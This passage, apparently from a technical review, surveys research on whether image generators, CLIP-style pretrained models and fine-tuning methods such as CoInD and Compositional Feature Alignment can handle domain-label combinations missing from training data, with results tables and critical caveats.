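Gaudi and colleagues tested how missing colour-digit pairs affect image generation, using digits in ten colours and classifiers to check whether each generated image had the requested colour and digit. With every pair in training, a standard diffusion model was right about 100% of the time when it received both labels and 98% when it combined scores. With some pairs missing, its success rates on those pairs were 33% and 7% respectively. Training a separate model for each factor hardly helped, with a success rate of 11%.

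Their method, CoInD, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. With $s$ for the model's estimated score, the penalty is the average of

$$\big\|\, s(x \mid c, k) - s(x \mid c) - s(x \mid k) + s(x) \,\big\|^2$$

over images with colour $c$ and digit $k$. It is zero when the log-density splits into a colour part and a digit part, which is the additive energy assumption again, now built into a generator. CoInD raised the success rate on the missing coloured digits from 7% to 52%. On 3D Shapes, with a training set laid out much like AXIS, it reached 91%, against 52% for a standard model with combined scores.

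Results on real faces were mixed. After training without smiling men, a standard model that received both labels produced them 3% of the time and CoInD 9%. When both models used combined scores, CoInD still produced smiling men only 9% of the time, slightly less often than the standard model, but its images were closer to real photographs of smiling men by a standard measure of image quality.

In *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025), the same three researchers removed blond women instead and tested whether the generated images helped a classifier. The standard model matched the requested attributes 41% of the time, and CoInD did so 85% of the time. This time they could strengthen one of the attributes during generation, which may partly explain why CoInD did so much better than it had on smiling men. They generated 20,000 images spread evenly over the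 four groups and trained a classifier for blond hair on these alone. The table compares it with classifiers trained on real photographs. Compositional risk minimisation (CRM) is Mahajan and colleagues' method, which builds the additive form into the classifier.

| Training data and method | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real, ERM | 87.0 | 4.0 |
| Real, group DRO | 91.7 | 71.7 |
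| Real, CRM | 93.0 | 73.3 |
| Generated by a standard diffusion model | 90.0 | 55.8 |
| Generated by CoInD | 84.1 | 80.7 |

CoInD's images gave the best worst-group accuracy, but overall accuracy was 9 points lower than with CRM. The standard model's images also beat ERM by a wide margin, but group DRO, without any images of blond women, did better still. Much of the benefit may therefore come from balancing the groups. The figures for real data come from Mahajan and colleagues' own experiments, so differences in image size and training could also affect the comparison.

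The same difficulty arises in medical imaging, where Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) call it the "imbalanced generator problem" in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*. Their generator, CompDiff, encodes a patient's age, sex and race separately instead of including them in a text prompt. They withheld 16 combinations of these attributes from training, eight at a time, and generated chest X-rays for them. For all 16 combinations, CompDiff's images were on average closer to real X-rays than those of two other generators. Two radiologists, who didn't know the source of each image, rated CompDiff's realism at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 2.36 for the generator that used prompts and 4.13 for one that adjusts its training loss across demographic groups.

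This is good evidence that a generator can combine familiar attributes in new ways. But all three attributes in the withheld combinations describe the patient, so the test covered new combinations of domain attributes, not new pairings of a domain with a diagnosis. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that pretraining on CompDiff's images improved classifiers, but they measured this on the usual test sets, not on the withheld combinations alone.

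Results also depend on how the generated images are used. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) reports better results from pretraining on balanced synthetic images of faces and birds, then training on real ones, than from mixing the two. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), adding 40,000 synthetic medical images to all 58,499 real ones raised the score of the worst subgroup from 0.17 to 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding the same synthetic images to only 500 real ones made the classifier worse. Both experiments concern groups that are rare or poorly served, whereas an absent domain-label pair has no real images to correct the generator's mistakes.

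Some methods avoid the problem by using information from outside the training grid. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds new combinations from patterns that a diffusion model has already learned, but it needs one example image of the missing combination. According to *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026), the outside information may also come from unlabelled images of the target setting or from a generator pretrained on a larger collection. If the generator was pretrained on web images, its training data almost certainly included blond women, so the pair is missing only from the classifier's own training data.

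## Does large-scale pretraining remove the problem?

Developers now often take a model already trained on a huge general collection of images (pretraining) and train it further on a smaller dataset for their task (fine-tuning). CLIP, which learned to match images with text, can classify images without fine-tuning (zero-shot classification). It compares each image with a short text for every label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match.

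Pretraining could help with a domain-label pair missing from the training set only because the pretraining data included that pair. It could also teach the model features that work for pairs it has never seen, which would actually solve combination shift. We can't tell from high test accuracy which has happened.

### Was the pair really missing?

LAION-400M is a public collection of captioned web images on which many CLIP models have trained. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed its near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous, and used most of the labels to train classifiers that sorted the whole collection. At least 7.9% of the images, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4%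 in ImageNet, an older standard collection. So even if a fine-tuning set has no sketches of dogs, a CLIP model may well have been pretrained on some.

To measure how much this matters, they trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy (%) on test sets after they removed images in the wrong style.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
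|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. This is domain shift, because a whole style was missing. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Some of what a model learns about labels from natural images therefore seems to carry over to renditions, although the added renditions may have included the tested labels.

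When pairs are withheld only from fine-tuning, the model may still have seen them in pretraining. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) used computer-generated images of objects in eight colours and four shapes, and withheld some of the 32 colour-shape pairs from fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, CLIP already named both the colour and the shape correctly in 87% of the test images of withheld pairs. Fine-tuning on other pairs raised this to 91%, so most of the final accuracy didn't come from recombining colours and shapes seen in fine-tuning.

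In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched the pretraining data directly. From two standard sets of captioned photographs, they selected examples whose objects had each appeared in a model's pretraining data, but never all together. The model had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph. CLIP models found photographs about as well for new combinations as for familiar ones, and were only slightly worse at finding captions for new combinations than for familiar ones.

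Success depended on how often each object had occurred in pretraining. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised the frequencies $f_1, \dots, f_n$ of the objects in an example by their geometric mean,

$$(f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n)^{1/n}.$$

If one object occurs in a million images and another in 100, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000, whereas the ordinary mean is about 500,000. A rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean a lot, even when the other object is very common. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the geometric mean for both new and familiar combinations.

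These results are good evidence that pretrained models can handle new combinations of objects. Combinations of domain and label may be harder, since a drawing style and the object drawn share the same pixels. The search also missed some combinations. It counted an object as present only if the caption mentioned it and an image tagger detected it, so a photograph of a dog on a sofa with the caption "my dog" would not count as showing both.

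### Training CLIP with chosen pairs missing

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) removed the doubt about pretraining by choosing the training data themselves. They trained CLIP models from scratch on captioned natural images and added drawings from DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (very simple line drawings).

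The sketch test split the labels into two groups, A and B. The model was always tested on sketches from group B and had to choose among all 345 labels. Every training mixture included natural images of every label, and the mixtures were similar in size.

| Training mixture | Shift at test time | Accuracy on sketches of group B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | Domain shift | 19.5 |
| Natural images and all other styles, no sketches | Domain shift | 30.1 |
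| Natural images and sketches of group A | Combination shift | 19.2 |
| Natural images, all other styles and sketches of group A | Combination shift | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of group B | None | 44.3 |

Adding the other styles raised accuracy by about 9 to 11 points. Adding sketches of group A didn't help, and with the other styles present it lowered accuracy by 2 points. So combination shift was slightly harder here than domain shift, even though the model had seen some sketches. For clipart the two were about equal, at 27.6% for combination shift and 27.4% for domain shift, and including the tested pairs raised accuracy to 36.6%.

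Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut. Every sketch in training shows an object from group A, so the model becomes more likely to predict group A labels for any sketch. This shortcut resembles the rule that any colour other than red means 0.

To test the explanation, they replaced the group A sketches with sketches of objects outside the 345 labels. Accuracy on group B rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles present, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. The increase to 36.9% closes slightly more than half of the gap to the model trained on the tested pairs.

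The result supports the shortcut explanation, but it doesn't show that the model stopped learning the shortcut. The objects in the new sketches are not among the possible answers, so even a model that strongly favoured those objects for every sketch could not choose them. A classifier in use would usually have to recognise both groups of objects, and then the shortcut would still do harm. The replacement sketches also came from a different collection, which may have affected the result.

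The main pattern held for two other collections of captioned images, other network architectures and another version of the training loss. Ordinary supervised classifiers also improved with more styles, although CLIP remained more accurate. The training sets had about half a million to ten million images, which is small for a CLIP model.

### Shared features

Kempf and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to compare how the models process different styles. These autoencoders break a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each label, the researchers measured how much the most important features overlapped between two styles. Training on more styles increased this overlap by about 7 percentage points for clipart and 3 to 4 points for sketches, the two styles where accuracy also improved most.

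Quickdraw is the clearest failure. With all other styles in training, the model correctly classified 50.7% of quickdraw images whose labels it had seen in quickdraw, but only 1.7% of those whose labels it hadn't. Captions that mentioned the style might have caused the model to separate quickdraw images from the rest, so the researchers removed the style from every caption. The final features of quickdraw images then moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on labels unseen in quickdraw was still only 0.7%.

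The earlier layers still represented quickdraw images differently. For example, the representations of a quickdraw dog and a painted dog were less similar than those of dogs in other styles, and fewer of the same neurons mattered for the prediction. Kempf and colleagues conclude that successful transfer requires shared features in the intermediate layers. Their evidence is correlational, because they didn't force the model to share features and measure the effect. Still, it suggests that matching only the final features across domains may not be enough.

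### More images or more pairs?

A larger dataset can contain more images of the same pairs or more pairs. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied these separately. They trained networks from scratch to predict two factors, such as colour and digit. Each factor had $n$ values, and each value occurred with $k$ values of the other factor in training. With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, a network was almost perfect on the six colour-digit pairs seen in training, but its digit accuracy fell by around 78% on the other three.

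Using four times as many images of the same pairs barely helped. But this experiment used $k = 1$, so the grid was a strict diagonal, the worst case for recovering missing pairs. We can't infer from this result whether more images would help on a connected grid.

Training on a larger share of the pairs did improve accuracy on new pairs. Below about 10% coverage, accuracy was no better than chance. Between 25% and 75% coverage it was 60–80%, and above 75% it exceeded 90% on most datasets. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Uselis and colleagues used the test pairs to choose when to stop training.

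The networks' features also became more regular as coverage increased. With most pairs in training, the features of an image were close to a sum of one vector for its colour and one for its digit:

$$f(\text{blue 7}) \approx u_{\text{blue}} + v_7 .$$

The average features of red 0s, red 7s, blue 0s and blue 7s then form a parallelogram, so the missing average, blue 7, is blue 0 plus red 7 minus red 0. The additive energy assumption leads to the same calculation for log-densities.

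Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features are exact sums of colour and digit vectors, and these vectors are sufficiently independent of each other, a linear classifier trained on two partners for each value can classify every pair correctly. The training pairs must also form a connected grid, which having two partners for each value doesn't guarantee.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* argues that perfect performance on new combinations requires such sums. Its proof covers factors with two values and linear classifiers trained on fixed features. If the classifier must be right on every combination, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from, then the changes for different factors must also be at right angles (orthogonal), so the parallelogram has to be a rectangle.

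A small example shows why the angle matters. Suppose red 0s are at (0, 0), red 7s at (0, 1) and blue 0s at (1, 0). The linear classifier with the widest margin, which gradient descent approaches, separates the digits along the line y = ½. It classifies blue 7s correctly because they are at (1, 1), above the line.

Now suppose changing red to blue also lowers the second coordinate by 0.8. Blue 0s are then at (1, −0.8) and blue 7s at (1, 0.2). The boundary stays at ½, so the classifier labels blue 7s as 0s. If the drop were only 0.3, blue 7s would still be on the correct side. A model can therefore get the labels right without exact right angles, which are needed only for identical probabilities.

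Existing models only partly meet these conditions. Across CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model) and DINO (which learns from images without captions), sums of separate vectors explained about 40–60% of the relevant variation in features, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Directions belonging to different factors were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 is exactly orthogonal. Models whose features were closer to such sums also recognised unseen combinations more accurately. These combinations were absent from the linear classifier's training data, but some may have occurred in pretraining.

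### Compositional Feature Alignment

Wang and colleagues try to produce orthogonal features during fine-tuning. Their method, Compositional Feature Alignment (CFA), adds two linear classifiers, or heads, to a pretrained encoder $\Phi$. The head $W_1$ predicts the label $y$, and $W_2$ predicts the domain $e$.

In the first stage, the encoder is frozen and only the heads learn. Leaving out scaling constants, they minimise the average of

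$$\ell(W_1\Phi(x), y) + \lambda\,\ell(W_2\Phi(x), e) \quad\text{subject to}\quad W_1 W_2^{\top} = 0,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The constraint makes every label direction orthogonal to every domain direction. In the second stage, the heads are frozen and the encoder learns to fit its features to them. Unlike DANN, CFA doesn't try to remove the domain from the features but gives it its own part of them.

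Wang and colleagues prove that the ideal features for a training image have the form

$$z = W_1^{\top} a_y + W_2^{\top} b_e,$$

where $a_y$ depends only on the label and $b_e$ only on the domain. The proof assumes that the encoder can place each training image wherever it likes. As they acknowledge, even perfect alignment on the training data doesn't guarantee that images of missing pairs will follow the same pattern.

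In the experiments, they set $\lambda$ to zero in the second stage because the domain loss did not affect accuracy there. The domain head then affects the encoder only indirectly, through the label directions chosen in the first stage. In their idealised analysis, minimising the label loss alone also leaves no domain part in the features, so the tested method matches the theorem less closely than the two-stage description suggests.

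They tested CFA on CG-Bench, a set of four datasets that they adapted to study missing pairs. The datasets are OfficeHome, DomainNet, iWildCam and FMoW, a collection of satellite images with 62 types of building or land use in five world regions. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in per cent on the held-out images, or for FMoW, on those from the worst region. "Averaging" means taking the mean of the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning.

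| | OfficeHome | DomainNet | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.0 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning with equal weight on each pair | 52.2 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 41.1 |
| CFA | 54.3 | 7.3 | 18.3 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with averaging | 52.5 | 8.7 | 13.7 | 40.6 |
| CFA, with averaging | 56.9 | 9.2 | 19.7 | 36.6 |

On OfficeHome, CFA improves on ordinary fine-tuning by 3.3 points, and accuracy on familiar pairs stays at 94.3%. On DomainNet, it gains nothing unless combined with averaging, and even then accuracy is only 9.2%. On FMoW, it improves on ordinary fine-tuning by 3 points, but weighting each region equally does just as well, at 41.8%. FMoW is also a weak test of missing pairs because its held-out images are simply the later ones.

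The gains are smaller with DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. CFA reaches 39.2% on OfficeHome's held-out pairs, compared with 38.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 40.0% for a linear classifier on the frozen features. The comparison may also favour CFA slightly, because Wang and colleagues chose CFA's settings on validation images of held-out pairs, then reused its second-stage settings for ordinary fine-tuning.

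CFA can be used without a domain label for every image. Its accuracy on OfficeHome's held-out pairs was 53.4% with 10% of the domain labels. With all domain labels predicted by CLIP, accuracy was 52.0%, only one point above ordinary fine-tuning.

### Are the held-out pairs missing or just difficult?

For OfficeHome and DomainNet, Wang and colleagues measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on every domain-label pair and held out the 20% with the lowest accuracy. These pairs were therefore already the hardest for CLIP before fine-tuning.

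| | OfficeHome: familiar pairs | OfficeHome: held-out pairs | DomainNet: familiar pairs | DomainNet: held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 89.2 | 50.3 | 61.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.3 | 51.0 | 82.0 | 7.5 |

Most of the gap existed before fine-tuning: 39 of the final 43 points on OfficeHome and 55 of 75 on DomainNet. The gap grew because fine-tuning helped the familiar pairs much more than the held-out ones, but the held-out pairs may be harder and might have improved less even with training images. Checking this would require fine-tuning on the held-out pairs as well and testing on the same images, much as Kempf and colleagues did for sketches. In their experiment, including the tested pairs raised accuracy by 16 points.

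Some of the difficulty probably comes from wrong labels. Wang and colleagues found photographs of President George Bush under the plant label "bush", and tables under the shape label "square". Selecting low-accuracy pairs is likely to pick out many such errors, which a better training method can't fix.

Missing data also seem to matter. When the same researchers fine-tuned CLIP on a random 80% of DomainNet, it stayed inaccurate on difficult pairs with few training images but did better on difficult pairs with more.

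In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to the text of its correct label before fine-tuning, and divided five standard datasets into well-matched and poorly matched images. The table shows average accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning.

| | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|
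| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP, loses almost 28 points on the poorly matched images. A model trained on the test domain loses 15 points, so these images are harder even without a shift. CORAL scores slightly below ERM in both columns, which suggests that matching features across domains also adds little to a strong pretrained model.

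### Tests of vision-language models

Models that combine images and language can fail on new pairs in ways that matter less for combination shift. Pearson and colleagues also fine-tuned ViLT on coloured shapes, and it was right about 95% of the time on familiar pairs and 77% on withheld ones. It often called a cyan cone a blue cone, which would not be an error if only the shape were the label. It also often called a grey cylinder a grey cube, which would still be an error.

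The same study tested a classifier built from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on withheld pairs from 60% to over 99%. When each image contained two objects, however, it chose a correct description from three options only 73% of the time, compared with 80% for CLIP and 99% for ViLT.

In scenes with several objects, a model must also work out which colour belongs to which shape. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, find that CLIP represents these links in a complicated way, which probably keeps it from generalising to new combinations. Transformers they trained from scratch learned to handle new combinations once the training data covered enough other combinations, so the limitation isn't inherent in transformers.

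For more recent models, the closest evidence concerns unusual scenes. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 vision-language models on 4,500 questions about images that contradict common expectations. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114, and the model has to report what he wrote. Each model first answered without the image. If that answer was wrong, the researchers checked whether the model kept it after seeing the image.

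GPT-5.5 kept its wrong answer 26% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. Rates for the open models ranged from 30% to 72%. In each family, the largest model did much better overall than the smallest. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, for example, the rate was 63% for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. These figures suggest that larger models are better at resisting their expectations, although Ma and colleagues conclude that they are not. Their conclusion fits the results for some categories of question better than it fits the average.

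A model that relies more on learned expectations than on the image could make the same kind of mistake on a missing domain-label pair. But these unusual scenes may have appeared in training, and some questions depend on arithmetic or customs rather than on a domain and a label. Wiedemer and colleagues searched CLIP's pretraining data for given pairs, but outside researchers can't do this for the proprietary models.
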